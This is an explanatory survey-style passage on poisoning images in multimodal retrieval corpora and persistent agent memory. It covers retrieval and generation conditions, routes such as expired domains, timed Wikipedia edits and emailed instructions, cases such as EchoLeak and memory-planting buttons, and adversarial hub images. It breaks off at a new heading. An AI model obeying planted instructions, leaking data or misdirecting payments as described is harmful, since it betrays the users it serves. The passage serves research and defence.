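# Poisoned images in multimodal retrieval corpora and persistent agent memory

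## How image retrieval and agent memory work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives relevant material from a stored collection, called the corpus or knowledge base, before it answers a question. In multimodal RAG, the collection also includes images such as product photographs, charts, news pictures, and scanned pages. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps, keep a similar store called memory. An agent writes records to its memory in one session and reads them in later sessions. Some of these records are images or descriptions of images.

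Corpus poisoning and memory poisoning are attacks on retrieval corpora and agent memory. The attacker plants an item, a later query retrieves it, and the item changes an answer or an action. The attack changes the model's input without changing its weights.

### One question from start to finish

A multimodal RAG system consists of a corpus, a retriever and a generator. Suppose a harbour museum runs such a system over its photo archive, and a visitor asks, "What colour is the lighthouse door?"

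The retriever begins by encoding the question. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns it into an embedding: a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that places similar things close together. The system encoded the archive's photographs earlier, when it loaded them, so it now has one list for the question and one for each stored item. To compare two lists $a$ and $b$, it usually computes their cosine similarity:

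$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the result is the cosine of the angle between them. Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. For $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.8,0.6)$, the similarity is 0.8. Some retrievers skip the division and use the plain dot product.

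The retriever then sorts the stored items by score and keeps the best $k$, usually a single-digit number. Finally the generator, a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text), receives the question together with those $k$ items and writes the answer. With $q$ for the question, $D$ for the corpus, $R$ for the retriever and $M$ for the generator:

$$Z_k = R(q,D),\qquad \hat a = M(q,Z_k)$$

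An item that ranks just below the cut-off has no influence on the answer $\hat a$, however misleading its content.

### Matching a sentence with a picture

The visitor's question is text and the photographs are pixels, so the retriever needs some common ground. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, give scoring formulas for the two usual arrangements. In caption-based retrieval, a captioning model $M_{\text{cap}}$ writes a description $c_i$ of each image $I_i$, and a text encoder $E_t$ embeds both the question and the description:

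$$S_{\text{caption}}(q,I_i)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\,E_t(c_i)\big),\qquad c_i=M_{\text{cap}}(I_i)$$

Shared-embedding retrieval does without the description. It relies on a text encoder and an image encoder $E_v$ whose outputs live in the same space, as in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned web images to put a picture near the words that describe it:

$$S_{\text{shared}}(q,I_i)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\,E_v(I_i)\big)$$

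Neither formula determines what the generator receives. Liang and colleagues pass the image to the generator under both arrangements, so their caption-based system uses the caption for search and the image for answering. Other systems pass on only the caption, so a false detail in a planted image can affect the answer only if the captioning model includes it in the caption.

Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested a caption-based system and a direct image system on 40 questions about one company's earnings calls. In the caption-based system, GPT-5 described every presentation slide, and both search and answer used only the descriptions. In the direct system, they embedded the slides as images with Jina Embeddings v4 and gave the images to the generator. Both systems retrieved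 five items per question. The direct system scored 13 percentage points higher on mean average precision, which measures how near the top of the list the right items appear. They attribute the gap to visual detail lost in captioning. That is plausible, but the two systems also used different embedding models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captioning.

Commercial platforms support both embedding images directly and converting them to text first. Microsoft offers the two as complementary paths in Azure AI Search, where it calls the conversion "image verbalization," and AWS lets customers of its multimodal knowledge bases choose either one. An outsider often won't know which method a target uses, so Liang and colleagues require the same planted image to work under both.

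A page-screenshot index stores and encodes each page of a document as a picture, without extracting the text first. The slide collection of Lumer and colleagues is a simple example, but many such indexes keep a separate embedding for each small patch of the page and add up the best matches, which is called late-interaction scoring.

### Memory: a corpus that the agent writes

Agent memory can run on the same machinery. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, describe the basic version. Each turn $i$ of a conversation contributes a user message $u_i$, an agent reply $a_i$ and possibly an image $x_i$. An encoder turns the three into one embedding $e_i$, and the system appends embedding and contents to the memory:

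$$e_i=\mathrm{Enc}(u_i,a_i,x_i),\qquad \mathcal M=\{(e_i,u_i,a_i,x_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

The corpus consists of records from the agent's past. When a new query arrives, the system picks the $k$ records with the highest cosine similarity to it and adds them to the model's input.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into phases, of which four make up the ordinary cycle of write, store, recall and use. (The remaining two cover sharing between agents, and deletion or rollback.)

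A memory entry can come from an explicit user request, an automatic summary of the dialogue, something the agent observed in its environment, or another agent's memory. During storage, the system indexes the entry and may compress it, merge it with others or drop it. If the system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may rank higher in later searches and seem more authoritative than the original entry. Memory formats differ in whether they keep an image as pixels, as a caption or as a line in a summary.

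Recall usually means a search by similarity, by keywords or through a graph of linked facts. Some agents skip the search. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of the agent framework OpenClaw, the software loads all its persistent files into the model's context at the start of every session, alongside the user's prompt. A record planted in those files therefore reaches the model without having to outrank other records. The last step is use, in which the recalled records shape the agent's plans, the tools it calls and the arguments it passes to them.

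Agent memory differs from a curated corpus mainly in who decides what goes in. A company picks the sources for its document index, even if carelessly, whereas an agent decides what to remember while doing other tasks, often from material written by strangers. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) studies an attacker who only publishes a document or image. A user later gives the file to an agent and asks an unrelated question about it. The file contains an instruction phrased like a request from the user, and the agent may save it as one of the user's preferences. Huang and colleagues call this the injection phase. In the trigger phase, which happens in a different session, the user asks for routine office work, and the agent recalls the stored rule and performs an extra action that leaks private data. Lin and colleagues describe the underlying problem as untrusted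 content entering memory as if the user had endorsed it.

This contrast is weaker for corpora crawled from the open web, since nobody vets each page there either. But an agent also rewrites what it stores, and the rewriting can itself cause harm. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows malicious content from its first storage to its later effects, gives an example. An attacker puts a payment procedure into a supplier's onboarding PDF, with a note that it applies only through June 30. The agent reviews the PDF on May 30 and saves the payment details as a supplier preference, but leaves out the expiry date. On July 13 it processes an invoice, recalls the preference and sends the money to an obsolete account. Checking the invoice would reveal nothing wrong, because the faulty input came from the PDF six weeks earlier.

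### The two conditions

For a planted image to affect the museum's answer, the retriever has to return it for the visitor's question, and the generator, with the image in front of it, has to give the attacker's answer. These are the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Write $s_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th highest score among the clean items, $E$ for the encoder or captioning pipeline that the system applies to images, $p$ for the planted image and $a^{*}$ for the attacker's answer. With a single planted image, the conditions are

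$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),E(p)\big)>s_{(k)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(q,Z_k)=a^{*}\ \text{ with } p\in Z_k$$

Both ideas come from work on text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted a few passages in a text corpus so that a model would give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. They framed this as an optimization problem, found it too hard to solve directly, and derived the two conditions as a workable substitute. One half of each passage was meant to match the question, and the other to make the false answer look well founded. With five such passages per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts, the model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 questions, even when the attacker had no access to the retriever. Their comparison with simpler attacks is the best evidence that both conditions matter. Planting copies of the question gave perfect retrieval (an F1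 score, which combines precision and recall, of 1.0) but produced the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. Text optimized only to force the answer had an F1 score of 0.0 and succeeded in 2%.

The two conditions can also conflict. As the copied question shows, the item that best matches a query may contain nothing misleading. Zou and colleagues could solve this by joining two pieces of text, one for each condition. An image on its own can't be split this way, so the same pixels have to meet both conditions. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied the conditions to multimodal systems in *Poisoned-MRAG*, and avoided this difficulty by planting image-text pairs in which the text alone produces the false answer.

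Liu and colleagues also state the conditions slightly differently. Their retrieval condition requires the planted pair to outscore every clean item in the corpus, which is stricter than requiring a place in the top $k$. This suits their set-up, where they plant five pairs per question and the system returns three, because pairs that outscore every clean item fill all three places. Their generation condition, like that of Zou and colleagues, tests the planted item as the only context. Zou and colleagues argue that an item that produces the attacker's answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside other items. This is a reasonable assumption, but the condition is exact only when $k=1$ or when the attacker has filled every place.

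Attacks on agent memory have a further requirement that comes before the other two. The agent has to save the planted content, and the content has to keep its harmful meaning when stored.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker can read the target model's internals, including its parameters, and use them to calculate which change to an image would raise its score, while a black-box attacker cannot. Papers define these settings differently. Zou and colleagues apply the distinction only to the retriever, and their attacker has no access to the language model in either setting. Liu and colleagues make the same division but call the two settings full access and restricted access. The black-box attacker of Liang and colleagues has no access to the retriever, the captioning model, the generator or the prompts. In common usage, a black-box attacker may send queries and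 study the replies, but Huang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both rule this out.

An attacker without access to the target model can still optimize images on a surrogate, a public model that may resemble the target. Bouzidi and colleagues, for instance, optimize their images on three public CLIP-type encoders and then test them on memory systems they treat as unknown.

A perturbation budget limits how far such optimization may alter a picture. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the added noise, the usual constraint is

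$$\tilde x = x+\delta,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 16/255 a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Liu and colleagues allow 32/255 in the version of their attack that perturbs the image. The limit is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and it applies only to attacks that spread small changes over the picture. Liang and colleagues instead edit one region, for example by changing an object's colour. This change is visible, and the attack relies on nobody knowing that the object looked different before.

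### Measuring success

Return to the lighthouse, with four clean photographs in the archive and one that an attacker planted. The scores are invented.

| Stored image | Similarity to "What colour is the lighthouse door?" |
|---|---|
| Close-up of the lighthouse, green door | 0.34 |
| Planted: the same close-up, door recoloured red | 0.33 |
| Lighthouse seen from the sea | 0.27 |
| Green garden gate | 0.22 |
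| Harbour at dusk | 0.19 |

If the system returns one image, the attack fails because the genuine close-up scores 0.01 higher than the planted image. If it returns two, the retrieval condition holds, and the generator receives both a green door and a red door. Its answer depends on which picture it follows. If the attacker had raised the planted image's score to 0.35, a system with $k=1$ would have given the generator only the red door.

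One question yields only a yes or a no, so researchers repeat the attempt over many questions and report rates. Say an attacker plants one image for each of 200 questions. The retriever returns the planted image for 160 of them, which is a retrieval success of 80%. Among those 160, the generator gives the attacker's answer 112 times, a generation success of 70%. End-to-end success is the share of all attempts in which both happen: 112 out of 200, or 56%. It equals the product of the other two rates:

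$$P(\text{both})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})=0.80\times0.70=0.56$$

Multiplying the retrieval rate by the generation rate gives the exact end-to-end success rate when the generation rate counts only attempts in which retrieval worked. Liang and colleagues measured the generation rate by giving every planted image directly to the generator, whether or not it had been retrieved. Their best shared-embedding retriever returned the planted image for 84.05% of questions when searching about 30,000 photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% of the planted images. The product of these rates is 58.4%, and the highest end-to-end rate they report for that generator and collection under shared-embedding retrieval is 58.97%, so the retrieved images were evidently about as misleading as the rest.

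The success rate of an attack on memory can also be estimated by multiplying the rates of its stages. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on each of 24 agent configurations, with the malicious content arriving in files or direct instructions. The content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. In 59.6% of those, the agent later recalled it, acted on it and caused the harm that the case defined. Multiplying the two rates gives 50.2%. The reported end-to-end rate is 50.3%, and rounding and averaging over the configurations could easily explain the difference.

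Papers name their metrics inconsistently. Liang and colleagues use "ASR-G" (attack success rate for generation) for the success rate when the planted image is supplied directly. Liu and colleagues use it for the share of queries that end in the attacker's answer after the system has searched the poisoned corpus. Theirs is already an end-to-end rate, so multiplying it by their retrieval rate would count retrieval twice. In memory studies, the opposite mistake is to leave out a step. Lin and colleagues point out that the activation rate among memories already in the store does not measure how often an attacker gets a memory written there.

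## How a malicious image gets into a corpus

Most attack papers start with the poisoned item already in the store. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) similarly complained that many papers on poisoned training data assumed the attacker could alter the data, and very few examined how. Their answers partly apply to retrieval corpora, because people build these from many of the same sources.

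### Images on the open web

The simplest way for an attacker to get an image into a corpus is to put it on a web page and wait for a crawler to collect it. The attacker needs no access to the target system, nobody reviews the page beforehand, and the image stays up as long as the attacker pays for the site. But the attacker can't make a crawler visit, and most web pages never enter a particular company's index.

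Carlini and colleagues found a way around this uncertainty. Many large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If the domain in an address has expired, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture there. For each of ten collections, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images.

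Even a newly released list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. To find out whether people still download from such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each list they studied and returned an error to every request. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

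Whoever buys a domain controls the picture but not its caption, which stays fixed in the list. This may help the attacker, because a system that searches by the listed captions would return the new picture for the same questions as the old one. The retrieval condition would then hold without any optimization.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, would expose the swap, and six of the ten collections now publish hashes. But websites constantly resize and re-encode their own pictures, which also changes the hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would discard the other 1.8 million images still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker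 can craft a malicious image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

### What indexing does to a picture

The processing an image goes through before a system can return it may weaken the attack. CLIP-type encoders shrink every image to a small fixed size, and websites often compress images again on upload. An edit like the lighthouse's red door should survive both, but faint noise spread over the whole picture is more fragile because lossy compression discards that kind of detail.

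Captioning can hide an attack as well as weaken it. The attack by Liang and colleagues relies on the captioning model describing the main subject and omitting the small detail they altered. The caption then passes a text check, but the false detail remains in the image, where a question can draw the generator's attention to it.

Deduplication could block or help the same kind of attack, because an edited photograph closely resembles its original. A strict near-duplicate filter might drop the planted copy. If the planted copy arrived first, the filter might drop the genuine photograph instead, and the attacker would no longer have to outrank it.

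### Edits to an open encyclopedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that about half of the reversions they counted on English Wikipedia came within five minutes, and about 90% within a day. An index that reads the live site would rarely pick up a bad edit. But many datasets come from periodic snapshots, which keep any bad edits they captured even after editors repair the articles.

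The attacker therefore has to edit an article just before the snapshot reaches it. At the time of the study, the English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, published the start times, and the pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. If $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot and $t_i$ the moment it reaches article $i$, then

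$$t_i \approx t_0 + \big(t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}\big)$$

where "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour, and about 32% of reversions took longer than that. An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. Weighing the two risks, they put the share of English articles that an attacker could poison at 6.5%. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

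They made no edits themselves, and they expect rate limits and address bans to keep real attackers well below these figures. The estimate may be too low for images, because reversion times cover only edits that somebody noticed and undid, and one wrong detail in a photograph is harder to notice than an insult. However, the standard article snapshots hold only text and refer to pictures by file name, so the attacker's file also has to stay in the media repository until the index builder downloads it.

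### Uploads and email

Anyone whose account has upload permission can add an image to a shared drive or company wiki, including contractors and people using stolen passwords. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they miss a false diagram that contains none. The file stays until someone deletes it, which may never happen on a neglected wiki.

Marketplaces and social networks are more open still, because their users are meant to upload content. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who adds one item to such a gallery. They tested this on an image-search application from Pinecone, a vector-database company, with an attacker who could upload pictures but not change the system's settings. The application was real, but its gallery held 200 benchmark photographs of birds, and no customers were searching it.

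An attacker needs no account to add an item to a corpus by email. The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's messages and files, so an outsider who emails an employee adds an item to that employee's corpus, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*. Only spam filters and a classifier for malicious instructions can block the message.

### Pictures on their way to an agent

A malicious image can also reach an agent through the user, who may give it a planted file. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents saved a rule planted in the file to memory about half the time when it arrived in an image, and more than nine times in ten when it arrived as plain text. Huang and colleagues suspect that the extra step of parsing an image makes an agent more likely to treat its contents as untrusted. In this attack, the written rule persists in memory, not the image.

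Bouzidi and colleagues alter pictures that the user shares in good faith. They name three ways an attacker could do this: compromising an image host, placing malicious software between the camera and the agent, or putting a prepared picture on a web page for the agent to save. Their experiments skip this step and start with the altered image already in the conversation. Nobody is likely to inspect such a picture, because the user believes it is their own.

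### What the attack papers assume

Three further attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attacker in *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) adds or rewrites captions and tags without changing the images. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) deals with clinical collections. Its attacker can't see the users' questions or the model, but has a small sample of similar data and can insert a few entries. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) plants a single page image, and Bouzidi and colleagues class it as needing direct write access.

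| Work | What the attacker plants | Access the attacker needs | How realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in the Metadata* | Captions and tags | Insert entries or rewrite existing ones | Rewriting other people's entries takes an insider or a breach |
| *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | A few image-text entries | Insert into a clinical collection | Demanding, unless the collection takes outside contributions |
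| Liu and colleagues | Five image-text pairs per question | Insert into the corpus | Plausible where uploaders write their own captions |
| *One Pic is All it Takes* | One page image | Direct write access | An upload or emailed document may be enough |
| Zhang and colleagues | One gallery image | Upload rights | Realistic for marketplaces and social media |
| Liang and colleagues | One edited image per question, without text | Insert or publish | Realistic, if a crawler collects the image |
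| Chang and colleagues | One text per question | Add one item, and query the embedding model | Realistic for email |
| Huang and colleagues | One file | Publish only | Realistic, but few users may pick up the file |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Noise on a user's own picture | Control of a host, app component or web page | The web page is realistic; the others need a separate break-in |

The table is ordered roughly from most access to least. Bouzidi and colleagues call their attacker strictly weaker than earlier ones. That is fair in terms of knowledge of the target, but intercepting someone's photograph is harder than uploading one's own.

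An openly published image enters the corpus only if the system collects it, but Liang and colleagues treat publishing an image as equivalent to inserting it. The success rates in these papers don't account for the probability of collection. If a crawler collected one in ten planted images, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time once its image is in the corpus would succeed 6% of the time overall. An attacker can partly compensate by publishing many copies.

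### Being retrieved from a realistic index

Once in the corpus, the item still has to rank above its competitors to be retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this step for text in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They planted malicious instructions in 11 standard search collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and ran 100 ordinary questions against each. The planted text never appeared among the five best matches that the system returned. Many earlier tests skipped this step by giving the malicious text directly to the model.

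Their solution resembles the two-part passages of Zou and colleagues. They put a short prefix $x$ before the malicious instruction $d$ and look for the prefix that maximizes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,d)\big)$$

where $q$ is the target question, $E$ the embedding model and $\Vert$ means that one text follows the other. The search samples many random prefixes, keeps the best-scoring fifth, and makes the tokens (word fragments) in those more likely in the next round. It needs only the model's outputs. For one question, this cost $0.21 with one of OpenAI's commercial embedding models.

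One planted text per question, with a prefix of five to ten tokens, reached the top five results almost every time on seven of the 11 collections. On harder collections, such as MS MARCO (web search) and ArguAna (arguments), about 15 tokens typically brought the rate above 80%. Putting the question itself in front of the instruction gave a rate of only about 20% on ArguAna. The abstract's claim of near-100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models" is therefore somewhat generous, and the comparison of eight models used a single collection of financial questions.

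The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, which depended on how well the clean documents matched the question. Chang and colleagues measured this match by the score of the fifth-best clean document. On MS MARCO, that score averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. A corpus with documents that closely match the question is therefore harder to poison than a large one with little on the topic.

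They also tested complete attacks on an assistant that searched one employee's mail in the Enron archive, a public collection of company email. They planted one message for each of ten common questions. The assistant often reworded the question before searching, and in one task this cut retrieval of messages that merely repeated the question to 56%. Messages with the optimized prefix were still retrieved nearly every time. How often the attacker's code ran depended on the system around the model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, ran it in 2–4% of attempts when working as a single agent. In a team of agents the rate reached 80%, perhaps because the agent that ran the code received it from a teammate and never saw the email.

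Chang and colleagues did not test a live system, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "in the wild". They also tested only search by embeddings. Many deployed systems add keyword search or a second model that re-ranks the results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. The attacker also has to know or guess the embedding model, since a prefix built for one often fails on another.

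In their only experiment with pictures, the query was an image and the planted item was text, and a few optimized tokens were again enough. How hard it is to get a planted image retrieved probably depends on its content. An image carrying an instruction to run code is unrelated to an employee's question, so it ranks low until the attacker optimizes it. An edited photograph of the right bird or building is relevant from the start, which is why Liang and colleagues got theirs retrieved without optimizing against any retriever.

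### Documented cases

The best evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory concerns the memories of chat assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, all of them text, from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses, some of them in health and finance, and free tools generated the buttons. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts changed a memory, but it notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

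EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Reddy and Gujral analyze, also began with text and used an image only to leak data. Aim Labs, a security research group, found it in January 2025. In the attack, an employee receives an email containing instructions phrased as ordinary business requests. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions, and puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because the target was a commercial product, but the attack was a researchers' demonstration.

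*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search an inbox and send out what it found. The attack worked every time in controlled tests.

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The closest thing they found to a planted image was in Conceptual Captions, where a domain's new owner, a domain-name speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement. Any index that refreshed its pictures from the dataset's URLs would have stored the advertisement under the old captions. In LAION-400M they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and saw nothing malicious. They also report no case of someone timing a Wikipedia edit to poison a snapshot.

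None of these works documents a confirmed case of a planted image changing a live system's answers, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Carlini and colleagues examined training collections as they stood in 2022, before most multimodal search products existed. Microsoft's method searches links for words such as "remember", so it would miss an instruction or a false fact inside a picture.

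## Images that are retrieved for many unrelated queries

An attacker who plants one image per question, as Liang and colleagues do, has to guess the questions in advance. A hub image avoids this, because the retriever returns it for many queries unrelated to its content. Some hubs arise without an attacker, and attackers can create others by exploiting the same embedding geometry.

### Natural hubs

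Take a set of points and list the $k$ nearest neighbors of each one. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, count how many of these lists a point $x$ appears on and call the result $N_k(x)$. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, since every point fills $k$ places on its own list. If some points appear on far more lists than that, others must appear on few or none. The first kind are hubs, and the second are antihubs. Skewness measures how lopsided the counts are:

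$$S_{N_k}=\frac{E\big[(N_k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and a long tail of very popular points makes it large and positive. For 10,000 random points in a cube, with $k=5$ and straight-line distance, Radovanović and colleagues found a skewness of 0.121 in 3 dimensions, 1.541 in 20 and 5.445 in 100. Another measure, the Robin Hood index, appears in *NeighborRetr* (2025) and is the share of list places that would have to go to different points for every point to have the same count. *GICDM* (2026) uses the share of antihubs and the average count of the most popular 1% of points, and both rise with the number of dimensions.

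Hubs appear because high-dimensional data have a nearly empty center. If each coordinate follows a normal distribution, the average distance from the center grows roughly as $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, while the spread of those distances stays about constant. The points therefore lie in a thin shell, though some are slightly closer to the center than others. In any number of dimensions, a point nearer the center is on average nearer to every other point. Radovanović and colleagues prove for normal data that, beyond some number of dimensions, this advantage keeps growing as dimensions are added. Because the other distances are so similar, a small advantage is enough to put a point on many nearest-neighbor lists. In real data, which form clusters, hubs tend to be near the cluster centers.

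Normally distributed points produce almost no hubs under cosine similarity, which might seem to protect retrievers. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and these points spread evenly in all directions, so no direction is central. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that scaling such points to unit length cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 in the highest dimension it tested.

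Trained encoders spread their embeddings unevenly. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru et al., 2021) examined four systems that search videos with text queries. Each system returned a few videos extremely often and others never. One of the systems showed the same pattern on four more datasets.

### Turning any image into a hub

Zhang and colleagues begin with whatever image the attacker wants to spread, such as an advertisement. They need white-box access to the encoders and a small sample of typical queries, but no knowledge of the other images in the collection. They embed $n=100$ sample queries, scale each embedding to length 1 and take the average, called the centroid:

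$$c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_t(q_i)}{\lVert E_t(q_i)\rVert}$$

Then they look for a change $\delta$ to the pixels of the starting image $g$ that turns its embedding toward the centroid:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(E_v(g+\delta),\,c\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{16}{255}$$

The method solves this with projected gradient descent. At each step, it calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the similarity, changes it slightly, and returns any pixel that has passed the limit to within it. After 1,000 steps, the picture still looks like the advertisement to a person.

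Aiming at the centroid raises the image's average similarity to all the sample queries at once. If $h$ is the image's embedding scaled to length 1, and $\hat q_i$ are the scaled queries, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\cdot\hat q_i = h\cdot c=\lVert c\rVert\cos(h,c)$$

The length of the centroid $c$ doesn't depend on the image, so the image with the highest cosine similarity to $c$ also has the highest average similarity to the queries. That average is at most $\lVert c\rVert$, which is larger when the queries point in more similar directions.

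### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the harbour museum's archive receives two questions, one about the lighthouse with embedding $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and one about a crane with embedding $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Their centroid is $(0.8,\,0)$. An attacker optimizes an unrelated advertisement until its embedding is $(1,\,0)$, which has the same direction as the centroid.

| Stored image | Embedding | Similarity to the lighthouse question | Similarity to the crane question |
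|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the lighthouse | $(0,\,1)$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Photograph of the crane | $(0,\,-1)$ | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Advertisement | $(1,\,0)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The advertisement ranks first for both questions, even though each photograph is the best possible answer to its own question. It also scores well on questions the attacker never sampled, such as one at $(0.96,\,0.28)$, which has a similarity of 0.96 to the advertisement.

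The attack can fail in three ways. First, the correct photographs may match their questions more closely. With embeddings of $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, each photograph would score 0.96 on its own question and rank above the advertisement. Second, the questions may point further apart. At $(0.28,\,0.96)$ and $(0.28,\,-0.96)$, they would each have a similarity of 0.28 to the advertisement, and a correct photograph scoring 0.6 would rank above it. Third, the pixel limit may keep the image's embedding from reaching the centroid. An advertisement stuck at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ scores 0.96 on the lighthouse question but 0 on the crane question.

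Real embeddings favor the attacker. In ImageBind, a public encoder for text, images and other kinds of data, Zhang and colleagues found that images had an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own correct captions, while the center of the text queries had an average similarity of 0.454 to the individual queries. The limit on pixel changes kept the planted image from reaching the center exactly, but its similarity to the queries still averaged 0.392. These are averages, and the planted image has to outscore the best clean image for each query, so it isn't always retrieved.

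### One image against 25,000 captions

The main test used MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The gallery held 5,000 images, and the queries were their 25,000 captions. Zhang and colleagues built 100 hubs separately, each from a random starting image, and added them to the gallery one at a time. On average, an ImageBind hub ranked first for 85.1% of the queries and in the top ten for 99.0%. Across the four encoders, the top-1 rate ranged from 62.0% on AudioCLIP, which often failed to find the right image even in the clean gallery, to 97.6% on a version of CLIP.

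The planted image ranked first for 21,136 queries, about 200 times as many as the strongest natural hub, which ranked first for 102. An even split would give each image five queries, so the natural hub had about 20 times the average. Zhang and colleagues explain their choice of target by saying that hubs emerge in central, high-density regions. Radovanović and colleagues, however, found that hubs in high dimensions are close to many points but lie in low-density regions. This fits the result better, because natural hubs are only a little closer to the center than their neighbors, whereas an attacker can place an image almost at the center, where it has hardly any competition.

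It may seem surprising that 100 captions were enough to predict the other 24,900. The reason is that the hub depends on the sample only through its average, and averages settle down quickly. If $\lVert c\rVert$ is the length of the centroid of all queries, the centroid $c_n$ of $n$ random ones points in nearly the same direction:

$$\cos(c_n,c)\approx\frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+(1-\lVert c\rVert^2)/n}}$$

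For ImageBind, $\lVert c\rVert$ is 0.454, the average similarity between the center and the queries. The formula gives a cosine of 0.45 for one query, 0.85 for ten, 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, success also leveled off at about 100 queries. When they replaced the centroid with the medoid, the single sample query closest to the rest, top-1 success dropped to 11.8%, because a real query has particular content that averaging removes.

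Top-1 success rose with the pixel limit, from 62.8% at 8/255 to 85.1% at 16/255, 90.5% at 32/255 and 91.5% at 64/255. The gains shrank because a larger limit adds little once the image is close to the centroid.

The choice of sample queries mattered much more. Top-1 success fell to 35.8% when the attacker replaced MS COCO captions with captions from a video collection, to 10.6% with captions of sounds, and to 4.8% with queries from a collection of bird photographs. An attacker therefore needs sample queries that resemble the real ones in subject and style, but does not need the real ones.

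### Searching with a picture

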